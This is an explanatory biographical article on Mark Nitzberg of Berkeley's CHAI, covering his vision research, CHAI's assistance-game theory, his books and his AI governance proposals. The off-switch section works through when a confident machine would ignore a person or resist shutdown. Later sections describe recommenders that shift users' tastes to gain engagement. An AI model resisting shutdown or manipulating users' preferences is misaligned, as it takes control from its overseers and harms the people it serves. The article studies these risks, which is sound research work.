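# Mark Nitzberg: directing CHAI, founding IASEAI and writing on AI governance

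## From computer vision to executive director of CHAI

Mark Nitzberg is an American computer scientist who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, one of the older university centres for AI safety. CHAI looks for ways to keep AI systems under human control. Its director, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, leads the research with the faculty and students around him, while Nitzberg is important as an organiser and go-between. He is also interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit membership body that holds a yearly conference. Nitzberg trained in computer vision and spent much of the following 25 years in industry. Since then he has written about how governments should regulate AI, nearly always with co-authors. This work includes the book *Solomon's Code* (2018) and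 a proposal to put risky algorithms through something like drug trials, and it draws on his experience of selling software as well as studying it.

YouTube illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is a digital platform, an online service that connects groups of users (viewers, video makers, advertisers) and collects data on them. The software that chooses which videos each viewer sees is a recommender algorithm. Its engineers build it with machine learning. Instead of writing the rules by hand, they start with a program that has a very large number of adjustable parameters and run a procedure that changes the parameters until the outputs fit the data, such as records of what people watched. In reinforcement learning, one kind of machine learning, the program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a number that the engineers define. If they define it as minutes watched, the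 program learns to show whatever keeps people watching, including videos they would rather not have spent time on. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, including what they failed to specify.

Recommender algorithms and programs that recognise faces are narrow AI, which is built for a defined task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Russell's arguments are mainly about machines at or beyond that level, while much of Nitzberg's policy writing starts from software already in use.

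### Computer vision and industry

When UC Davis announced a Future of Work talk by Nitzberg in January 2020, it described him as a "stowaway student at MIT" during the AI wave of the early 1980s. In an interview for the same series, posted that March, he credited early mentorship from Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum with shaping his views on AI, according to PrivacyTools' *Mark Nitzberg*, a copy of his Wikipedia article.

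Smithsonian Magazine puts Minsky and Weizenbaum at opposite ends of the spectrum on AI. Minsky helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he spent his career trying to build it. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' sentences back on them like a therapist. MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85* recounts that many users felt they were talking to an empathic psychologist, and that Weizenbaum grew sceptical of AI as a result. PrivacyTools reports Nitzberg's debt to both men but gives no specifics, so tracing any of his later views to either would be guesswork. Still, Davis Media Access' *Artificial Intelligence or Sophisticated Mimicry* (2020) records that he gave a talk in Davis under that title, which is more or less the question ELIZA raised.

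After a degree in mathematics and music composition at the University of Oregon, Nitzberg took a doctorate in computer science at Harvard under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to the study of vision. His thesis, "Depth from Overlap" (1991), is about how a single image shows which surface lies in front. With two eyes or a moving camera, one can work out distances by comparing views. A single photograph offers only one view, yet anyone can see at once that a cup in it stands in front of a book. One clue is that the edge of the book stops at the cup's outline, so the two lines form a T. The crossbar belongs to the nearer surface and the stem to the farther one, which presumably continues out of sight.

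Nitzberg and Mumford had turned this into an optimisation problem in a 1990 conference paper, *The 2.1-D Sketch*. Ordinary methods divided an image into regions without overlap, but theirs let regions overlap, stacked from front to back. It searched for the stack with the lowest total penalty, where a hidden stretch of outline added more the longer it was and the more sharply it bent. The result gives the order of the surfaces but not their distances, hence "2.1" dimensions, barely more than a flat picture. Nitzberg and Takahiro Shiota also published an image filter in 1992 that smooths away noise while keeping edges and corners sharp. This work belongs to an older style of AI, in which the designers wrote down the quantity to minimise and knew what each term in it was for.

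Nitzberg's patents draw on the same skills. PrivacyTools lists three from 1998 and 1999, with R. D. Powell, on hiding identifying information in images and other signals. Such an image signature consists of small changes to chosen pixels, too slight to bother a viewer, that let an owner recognise a copy later. According to official biographies, he was a principal at Viaweb, which UC Davis credits with the world's first e-commerce platform, and then founding chief executive of Blindsight, which made assistive technology for people with low vision. Amazon's subsidiary A9 bought Blindsight, and Nitzberg became A9's director of computer vision products. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025) also lists work at Bell Laboratories and Microsoft, and ventures in health care, finance, education and development aid.

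### The idea behind CHAI

Russell founded CHAI in 2016 with a group of other academics, and its central idea came from him and his research colleagues. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give the machine a fixed objective and assume that they have stated it completely and correctly. His example is the recommender algorithm that maximises "engagement", which he blames for a drift toward political extremes. Researchers still dispute how much of that drift the algorithms caused, but whatever the answer, engagement is not the same as what users want.

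In CHAI's alternative, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. The mathematical version is an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine are partners, both scored by how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, which only the person knows.

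Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch. The paper treats the general case, but suppose for illustration that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the machine knows these odds but not which case it is in. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a well-informed person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. A machine whose only objective is the person's benefit therefore does best by letting the person control the off switch, even without a separate rule requiring it to obey.

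The extra 4 points come entirely from what the person knows and the machine does not, so they shrink as the machine grows more confident:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a well-informed person | Gain from waiting | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
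| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the machine is certain, the person's input adds nothing. Acting and waiting are both worth 10, so any small penalty for waiting would lead the machine to act.

The last column drops the assumption that the person always judges correctly. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, equally often in good and bad cases, waiting in the original example is worth 6 − 10*e*. With one mistake in ten, waiting is worth 5, still well above the 2 from ignoring the person. At four in ten the two are equal, and beyond that, by the machine's own calculation, ignoring the person is worth more. For a machine at 0.99, ignoring the person is worth more once the person errs more than one time in a hundred, and people err more often than that in most real decisions.

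Russell concedes in the 2020 report that a machine that starts from wrong assumptions, and becomes wrongly certain that it knows what people want, can still resist shutdown. He claims only that the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem, which seems about right. The argument makes obedience depend on calibration, that is, on whether the machine's confidence of 0.6 is justified, and nothing in the game guarantees that it is. A companion paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues, *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), found that the best performance lies somewhere between perfect obedience and perfect obstinacy. Russell infers that commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

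The basic game has two other gaps that matter for the policy arguments Nitzberg later took up. It includes only one person, while real systems serve millions who want different things. It also assumes that preferences do not change. Russell acknowledges in his report that a machine built on that assumption might freely change what people want, which is close to the complaint about recommender algorithms that motivated the new model.

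According to the 2020 report, the field was unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. Three years later, after the release of ChatGPT, Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* about large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text whose inner workings their makers cannot explain. In the report's best example, CHAI researchers and collaborators had beaten superhuman programs at the board game Go with a strategy that no human player would fall for. This is good evidence that a system can look reliable and still fail badly, but it provides no evidence that assistance games scale.

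### Running the centre

Accounts of when Nitzberg arrived differ by a few months. SCAI calls him CHAI's "founding Executive Director", which suggests 2016, while *Mark Nitzberg* on The Org, a company-profile aggregator, gives February 2017. CHAI's progress reports date the centre to 2016 but do not give a date for his appointment. Most likely, the centre opened in August 2016 and filled the post the following winter, which would make him "founding" in the sense of being the first to hold it. The Org lists his duties as operations, strategic direction and advice on the policy implications of technology. According to UC Davis, in 2020 he also headed strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the larger group that houses CHAI.

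CHAI is small by AI industry standards. In 2020 Russell reported 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5 across Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. There were also undergraduates and interns. CHAI researchers select and supervise the interns, so the programme also trains the researchers to manage people.

CHAI's yearly workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said it had led them to change their work significantly, though people tend to give their hosts favorable answers. Russell (2022) reports in *CHAI Progress Report* that the 2021 workshop, also online, drew over 150 people from more than 100 institutions, and that CHAI researchers produced 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Student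 researchers produced 32 papers in the year to April 2023.

CHAI's money comes mainly from gifts, mostly from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had provided over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds somewhat more than $120,000, so Open Philanthropy's share was about 95% of the three together. CHAI's *About* page also names the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California research institute, as sponsors. The first workshop to receive government money was a three-day meeting of 51 people on provably safe AI in October 2022, supported by the US National Science Foundation.

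CHAI commented on the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI in 2019 and on US guidance for regulating AI applications in 2020. People other than Nitzberg did much of the work described in its reports. Caroline Jeanmaire, then its director of strategic research and partnerships, presented on the US guidance. Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist, helped write a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm they used. Russell met ministers, legislators and officials in many countries. In its 2023 report, CHAI called his involvement "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's version of the law included that classification, but the final Act of 2024 left it out.

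Nitzberg's contribution is harder to measure, as is usual with administrators. He is not listed as an author on any of the fourteen research outputs that the 2020 report highlights. The reports are credited to Russell "and staff", so he very likely helped write them.

CHAI has since published less about itself. In August 2026 its website still presented the May 2023 report as current, and no later report has updated its staff or budget figures. CHAI continues to do research, and its news page leads with work by Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh on how a program can learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. In a related paper, the same four asked whether calling on a mentor helps when a program has learned the wrong goal in training and meets an unfamiliar situation. They answered "mostly yes" but found substantial weaknesses in the current methods.

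## A book on AI and power, and a case for drug-style trials, 2018–2019

In his first years at CHAI, Nitzberg also worked on a book for general readers, *Solomon's Code*, which Pegasus Books published in November 2018. His main co-author was Olaf Groth, a professor of strategy at Hult International Business School, and Dan Zehr, an economics reporter, worked on it with them. Groth, Nitzberg and Mark Esposito had earlier published a version of the book's closing proposal in *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy*, an article adapted from the manuscript.

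### The argument of *Solomon's Code*

Groth and Nitzberg are optimistic about AI. They expect a "symbiotic relationship" between human and machine intelligence to extend what people can do, and they devote the second half of the book to the rules needed to achieve this, according to *Solomon’s Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019), a reader's summary with page references. About a third of the book is on geopolitics. Countries want different things from AI, and Groth and Nitzberg expect the resulting fights over regulation to be about "values, trust and power".

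*Rules for Robots*, a companion article by Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito, compares China with the United States. It describes Sesame Credit, a Chinese programme that scored people on a scale of up to 800 points. A pregnant woman of 28 would score better than an 18-year-old buying a motorbike, and someone with 300 points might be unable to book an international flight. The official aim was to create trust in a country where buyers struggled to find genuine goods and lenders had no credit ratings to rely on. Groth and his co-authors mainly feared that the state would use such scores to enforce obedience. But they also describe Los Angeles street cameras that record people near crime scenes, so that bystanders end up in police databases.

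Some of the book's details have not held up. The authors expected Sesame Credit to become compulsory by 2020, but it remained a commercial scheme, and the government's separate social credit system never gave every citizen a single national score. They also write that American judges cannot explain the risk scores they use to set bail because the algorithms are neural networks. The obstacle with COMPAS, the best-known such program, was that the company kept its formula secret. A disclosure law could fix that, but nobody yet knows how to fully explain a large neural network.

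The book sorts countries and companies into types with colourful names, though these work better as descriptions than as a classification. The United States and China are "Cambrian Countries", Russia and western Europe are "Castle Countries", and Nigeria, Indonesia, India and Barbados are among the "Improv Artists". Japan is "Astro Boy", after the comic-book robot, and Canada is "the CERN of AI", after the physics laboratory that many countries share. The "Knights of the Cognitive Era", which build military AI, include the United States and China again, along with Israel. The "Digital Barons" are companies such as Google and Alibaba.

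On personal choice, the authors worry mostly that machines will hold people to their past choices. Software learns from what people have done, so it misses beliefs they have only just formed and values they have never acted on. *Rules for Robots* gives the example of an animal lover whose self-driving car swerves to spare an animal, at some risk to the driver. After having children, the same person might not want the car to swerve, but the old data wouldn't show it. In *AI & Global Governance*, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018) ask whether machines will respect a "right to self-reinvention". They also see benefits, including travel plans that cut carbon emissions and perhaps better matches between romantic partners.

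Their remedy is a "Digital Magna Carta", a charter of human freedoms in the age of AI, named after the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The analogy is a little awkward, since the new charter would restrain the Digital Barons. They also propose a new global institution. *Rules for Robots* describes a central team to track developments in AI and an open congress in which governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations negotiate the rules, partly online to keep costs down. The institution could be independent or part of the United Nations. The authors reject the model of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund because it would give countries such as China, India and Nigeria too little say.

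It is less clear how much force the institution would have. The reader's summary quotes page 233 on a body with "a mutually accepted verification and enforcement capacity". The authors consider precedents as strong as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors, but by page 249 they prefer "new governance", which gets its legitimacy from broad participation and sound standards. Such a body can persuade, but it cannot inspect a laboratory that refuses entry. The charter is also mostly unwritten. *Rules for Robots* offers nine questions for it to settle, such as whether people may opt out of AI applications, but no draft articles.

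The book drew few independent reviews. Publishers Weekly's *Solomon's Code* (2018) called it nuanced and "refreshingly calm", but found the charter "perhaps overly idealistic" and thought the book played down the threat to jobs. The reader's summary is also favourable, though it criticises the thin referencing and lack of an index. Pegasus reissued the book in August 2021 as *The AI Generation* by Groth, Nitzberg and Zehr (2021). Its contents list has eight chapters, a postscript and now an index. The chapters on symbiosis and on the global race for influence are in the same places as before, so the update probably added to the argument rather than rewriting it.

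### The case for drug-style trials

In August 2019 Groth, Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a much more specific proposal in Wired magazine. They called for an agency for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) credits only Groth and Nitzberg, but the Wired article's byline also includes Russell, and its diagnosis is close to his criticism of the standard model.

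Their argument starts from the fact that what people see in a news feed changes what they like, whereas the feed's designers assume that each user has fixed tastes for the algorithm to discover. A reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded for clicks can therefore do well by changing the user. They hold that such algorithms, together with bots that amplify targeted messages, have increased political radicalism. Ordinary software tests miss the problem because they check whether a program does what its designers intended, and a feed that collects more clicks passes even if it radicalises people.

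Drug regulators face a similar difficulty, since nobody can learn all of a drug's side effects by inspecting the molecule. The authors therefore propose an agency with technical and social expertise, and triggers that determine which algorithms it reviews. A system under review would go through a simulation of its social effects, then a trial on a small group of users, before general release.

A made-up example helps test the claim about the designers' mistake. Suppose a feed shows one user 100 posts a day for 30 days, and each day's posts are either all moderate or all extreme. The user always clicks on 10% of moderate posts. The user clicks on 6% of extreme posts on the first day but acquires a taste for them, so the rate rises by one percentage point with each day of exposure until it reaches 20%.

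| Day | Clicks that day, moderate feed | Clicks that day, extreme feed | Total so far, moderate | Total so far, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 14 | 90 | 90 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 150 | 195 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 300 | 495 |

A system that maximises the next click shows moderate posts, because they have a 10% chance of a click and the alternative has 6%. The user never acquires the new taste, so the system makes the same choice every day and ends the month with 300 clicks. A system that maximises the month's clicks gets fewer on each of the first four days, matches the first system's total on day 9 and finishes with 495.

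In this example, the algorithm that treats tastes as fixed is harmless, and the one that can exploit changes in taste causes the trouble. The Wired article's claim holds if it is about what designers believe, though it seems wrong if it is about the algorithm. If tastes were fixed, extreme posts would always get 6%, and both systems would stay moderate. Designers who believe tastes are fixed will therefore miss the danger of switching from maximizing the next click to maximizing the month's total.

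The next-click system also carries some risk. If a five-day experiment or a week of heated news fills the feed with extreme posts, their click rate on the sixth day is 11%, and the system selects them from then on. Click counts would not reveal the problem, because they don't measure what happened to the user. The extreme feed gets 63 clicks to the other feed's 70 in a one-week test, but 65% more clicks in a one-month test.

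### Evidence from simulations and real feeds

Three years later, Russell and other researchers with CHAI ties built a more serious version of this example in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). They simulated users whose tastes were positions on a circle and drifted toward whatever the users expected to see more of. Users chose more predictably at some positions, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there. The researchers compared recommenders that optimized for the next click with ones that optimized over a long horizon. They also trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from either their original tastes or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

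| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes | Value by tastes formed under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system gained 31% in engagement by steering users to one part of the circle, where they enjoyed items that had no value to them by their original tastes. The next-click system pushed them the same way, but less. The penalty largely solved the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system, which few companies would consider slight. They also say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but provides little evidence of how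 often it operates on real platforms.

Large experiments on real users have found smaller effects than the Wired article would suggest. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. The three-month experiment had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes barely changed. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics also tried removing reshared posts and reducing content from like-minded sources, and neither changed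 attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

These results are evidence against the simple view that ranking algorithms make people radical and that switching them off would help. They don't settle the question, because three months without the algorithm may not undo years with it, and the participants' friends were still using the ordinary feed. The chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy content, so it is a poor stand-in for a harmless one.

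Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted specific content instead in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Their browser extension reordered participants' feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension either moved flagged posts down or added more of them for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

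The 1,256 people who finished the study rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three years of the national trend in polarisation. That is striking for one week, but the intervals come close to zero and nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Anger and sadness also shifted by 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but these shifts no longer appeared in the surveys afterwards.

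This is good evidence for part of the Wired argument, that what a feed shows can change how people feel about their opponents. The evidence on the profit motive is weaker. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than moderate political ones, and neither treatment significantly changed how much people used X, reposted or liked. In the made-up example, the incentive comes entirely from extreme posts eventually earning more clicks. A ten-day study could miss a taste for extreme posts that takes longer to develop, but so far the published experiments have not shown a real feed changing people's tastes to gain clicks later.

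### Objections to the drug model

A commentary on the Future of Life Institute website agrees that testing lets doctors use drugs whose workings they do not understand, and that opaque AI needs rigorous testing for the same reason. But it concludes that an FDA-style system "would neither be practical nor effective" for such complex technology. One practical problem is that regulators could not review every software update. An approved drug stays the same, but a platform may retrain its recommender every day, and users' behaviour changes the output even when the code does not change.

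The triggers in the Wired proposal are a partial answer, because they would let an agency ignore routine updates and review the changes most likely to matter. The FDA has since adopted something similar for medical software. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the product, and changes within the plan need no new application. This works when a company can describe in advance what will change and how it will check the result. Such a plan seems harder to write for a feed that adapts to each user.

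Diffuse harm is probably the tougher objection. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new feed draws one user in 10,000 into violent extremism. A trial with 1,000 people on that feed would have about a 90% chance of including no such case, but releasing it to a billion users would produce 100,000 cases. Drug trials miss rare side effects too, which is why regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Doctors can often trace liver damage to a pill, but a person's politics have many causes, so extremism would be harder to trace to a feed. A trial that compares individual users would also miss most of the feed's effects on people who never use it, which spread through friends, elections and the press.

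The proposed trials would address social effects in the simulation stage, which raises the question of who checks the simulator. Carroll and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how accurate such a model can be. They trained a second model on the simulated users' past choices, as a company might do with its own data, and compared its estimates with the true values. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but it scored the manipulative long-horizon system at 1.28 by users' original tastes, when the true value was −0.08, and at 2.05 instead of −1.09 by the random-feed standard. An agency could have used this model to choose between two feeds, but if it had approved anything with a positive score, it would have approved the worst one. The test also used only artificial users, in a world without friendships or elections.

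The philosopher Carissa Véliz also argues for testing AI like drugs, but for a different reason. In *We should test AI the way the FDA tests medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), she calls for randomised trials of predictive algorithms because their predictions can cause the outcomes they predict. For instance, a bank that wrongly predicts that a borrower will default may charge so much interest that the borrower does default. Randomised trials suit this problem better than they suit radicalisation because the outcome is specific to one person and easy to record.

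The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, examined the FDA's record in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Its researchers saw the agency's control over market entry as a way to make companies produce information, as well as a safety check. They also noted that AI lacks the agreed thresholds for safety and effectiveness that an approval process needs. For social media feeds, the power to make companies produce information may be the best argument for the Wired proposal. Researchers needed Meta's cooperation for the 2020 election experiments, and Piccardi's team had to build a tool to work around X. A company that needed approval would have to run such studies itself or let others run them, even if the agency seldom refused anyone. Nitzberg later defended expert agencies, adapted to AI, in *When code isn't law*, a 2024 paper with Brian Judge and Russell.

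### Pre-release approval in late 2026

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a feed algorithm or a general-purpose AI model. The FDA does not hold most software to the standard it sets for new drugs. Many medical algorithms need no FDA approval, and those that do often reach hospitals without clinical trials, according to Scientific American's *Medical Algorithms Need Better Regulation*. China comes closer to requiring approval for chatbots and other generative AI. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer services to the public that could sway opinion. The rules are at least as much about controlling political content as about safety.

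The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before a company may sell a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. In most cases the company assesses itself, so the process is closer to self-certification than to drug approval. Most of the requirements for these systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

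Feeds are not on the high-risk list. They come under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommender systems every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission can fine a platform for a poor assessment, but the platform does not need the Commission's approval to launch a feature.

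## Governing the toolbox, the pause letter and licensing, 2020–2024

In 2020 Nitzberg turned from feed algorithms to the wider question of what a government should regulate when it regulates AI. He wrote a paper on it with John Zysman, a Berkeley political scientist who studies how new technologies change economies. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, published the paper, which takes a rather different position from the Wired article of sixteen months earlier.

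### The toolbox

In *Governing AI*, Zysman and Nitzberg (2020) describe machine learning as statistical inference from correlations in training data. They conclude that it works well on inputs similar to that data and poorly on others, so people can rely on it only for well-defined tasks.

Zysman and Nitzberg therefore want policy to deal with narrow AI and leave AGI aside, as the US government did in its guidance of November 2020. They write that it is "fanciful to legislate about something that does not yet exist", but the "something" they mean is a conscious machine. AGI needs only competence, not consciousness, so the remark doesn't address the problem of control that CHAI studies. They partly acknowledge this, saying that they are setting AGI risk aside even though it belongs to Nitzberg's "professional responsibilities and commitments", and a footnote allows that general AI may eventually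 arrive. This looks like a choice of subject rather than Nitzberg dismissing the risk.

They propose instead to govern the "toolbox", their term for algorithms, data, computing power and digital platforms taken together. A platform collects data on its users, engineers train algorithms on the data, and better algorithms bring the platform more users. Regulating AI alone would be like regulating only steam engines when factories first appeared.

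Clearview AI is an example. Its customers could upload a photograph of a stranger and get back the person's name and whatever was online about them. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had adopted it, with little scrutiny. Many companies could match faces, but Clearview had three billion images to match them against. Later events support the toolbox analysis. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview over how it had gathered and used the pictures, without needing a law on AI, although collecting the fines has proved harder.

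Later research has weakened the YouTube example. Following the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, Zysman and Nitzberg say that YouTube's recommender kept people watching by showing them ever more extreme videos, leading them from jogging to ultramarathons and from Trump rallies to Holocaust denial. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later tracked what a sample of Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. They found that extremist videos mostly reached people who already subscribed to such channels or followed links from elsewhere. Clearview better supports the general point that a narrow goal pursued at enormous scale can have effects nobody put into the goal.

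In the paper, Zysman and Nitzberg mostly ask questions about who should govern. Cities had regulated Uber, California had passed a privacy law inspired by Europe's, and governments were setting up international panels. Different interests dominate in each forum, so the choice of forum partly decides the result. Zysman and Nitzberg distrust self-regulation, citing the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max as a warning, but they also suspect that public authorities need know-how that only companies have.

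They are more definite about what a regulator should target. They think algorithms are a poor choice because reading code takes skilled staff every time, explaining a deep learning result may be logically impossible, and companies would fight in court to protect their intellectual property. Data matters more, because it carries past bias into new decisions and somebody has to decide who may collect and share it. Regulating actors makes sense for the big platforms, which operate across sectors. But "outcomes are really the issue", and these differ by sector, since a mistaken diagnosis matters more than a mistaken shirt advertisement.

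The best passage is about governments' own use of AI. An engineer running for mayor of Grenoble once said there was a single best way to collect garbage. That is true only if everyone agrees on the goal, including whether every district should get the same service, and people hold elections to argue about such goals. A program couldn't settle the disagreement by measuring what citizens want, because their values change during political conflict. CHAI's basic assistance game leaves out this difficulty because it assumes one person with fixed preferences.

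Two footnotes mark a thought as Nitzberg's own, which is rare in his joint work. In one, he notes that the host of a recorded Zoom call with 230 people on camera was in effect capturing surveillance video from 230 locations, with everyone's implicit permission. In the other, he observes that his cappuccino maker grinds, foams and brews, but people still have to refill the milk and empty the grounds. He concludes that a machine that can perform a task may still be unfit to replace the person who does the whole job. Zysman and Nitzberg argue more generally that the effects on work depend on how firms deploy the tools, and they returned to the subject in a 2024 paper on generative AI and work.

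Two years after *Solomon's Code* proposed a global institution, Nitzberg and his new co-author expected international governance to be "mostly talk". Their best hope was a deal between the United States and Europe, like the bargains behind trade policy after the Second World War.

*Algorithms, data, and platforms*, a 2022 article by Nitzberg and Zysman in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, recommends that governments combine rules for each sector, where benefits and drawbacks vary with the use, with general principles that hold across sectors. Between countries, it recommends interoperability instead of shared goals, so that different national systems can work together. Hypothetically, if the EU and the United States disagreed about patient privacy but accepted the same accuracy test for diagnostic software, a manufacturer could run the test once, though it would still have to meet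 both sets of privacy rules.

This aim is modest enough that rivals might agree to it. It suits products whose benefits and harms occur where they are sold. But if a model trained in one country can help people attack computers in another, the second country has a stake in the first one's rules, and compatible paperwork won't help much.

### The limits of 2020 and the systems of 2026

Zysman and Nitzberg also listed things that AI could not do, and most of the list is out of date. They wrote that a machine shown a ball hitting a cube might detect the pattern but could not identify what caused the collision. In the same month, David Ding and colleagues at DeepMind published a neural network that answered questions of this kind about short videos with good accuracy. Zysman and Nitzberg also gave the example of a self-driving system that fails to see that a child may follow a ball into the street,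 a risk that any current chatbot will point out from a photograph.

They also claimed that AI only matched questions to passages in a text, and that it "could never build a rocket after analyzing a book on rocketry". The rocket claim seems to be untested, but models now make new things from what they have learned. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes an OpenAI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

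The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network and did original security research along the way. Conditions favoured the models, since safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Even so, a program that fails outside its training data would not have succeeded.

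The claim about judgement has held up better. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Caution or habit may explain some of that, but the figure fits the idea that people supply the context. The claim about emotion is almost impossible to test, because Zysman and Nitzberg tie understanding a feeling to sharing it, and no behaviour could prove that a feeling is shared.

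Their description of machine learning is still broadly right, but they were wrong to infer from it that the resulting systems could not work through unfamiliar situations. They did often qualify their claims with "yet" and "for now", and they said that AGI would take significant breakthroughs.

Most of Zysman and Nitzberg's governance conclusions did not depend on the inference. A legislature that opposes bias still has to define it in terms that somebody can check. Training data still reflects past decisions, and a city still cannot decide what it wants on grounds of efficiency alone. Their advice to confine policy to narrow AI has held up least well. One model can now write software, answer medical questions and attack networks, so no sector's regulator is responsible for all of it, and some of the danger exists before anyone deploys it in a sector. The 2020 paper does contain a partial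 remedy. Zysman and Nitzberg thought that platforms might need their own rules because they cut across sectors, and the same reasoning applies to the few companies that make the strongest general-purpose models.

### The pause letter

In its 2023 progress report, CHAI called the release of ChatGPT a turning point and an opportunity to pay more attention to emerging regulation. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is also one of CHAI's sponsors, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

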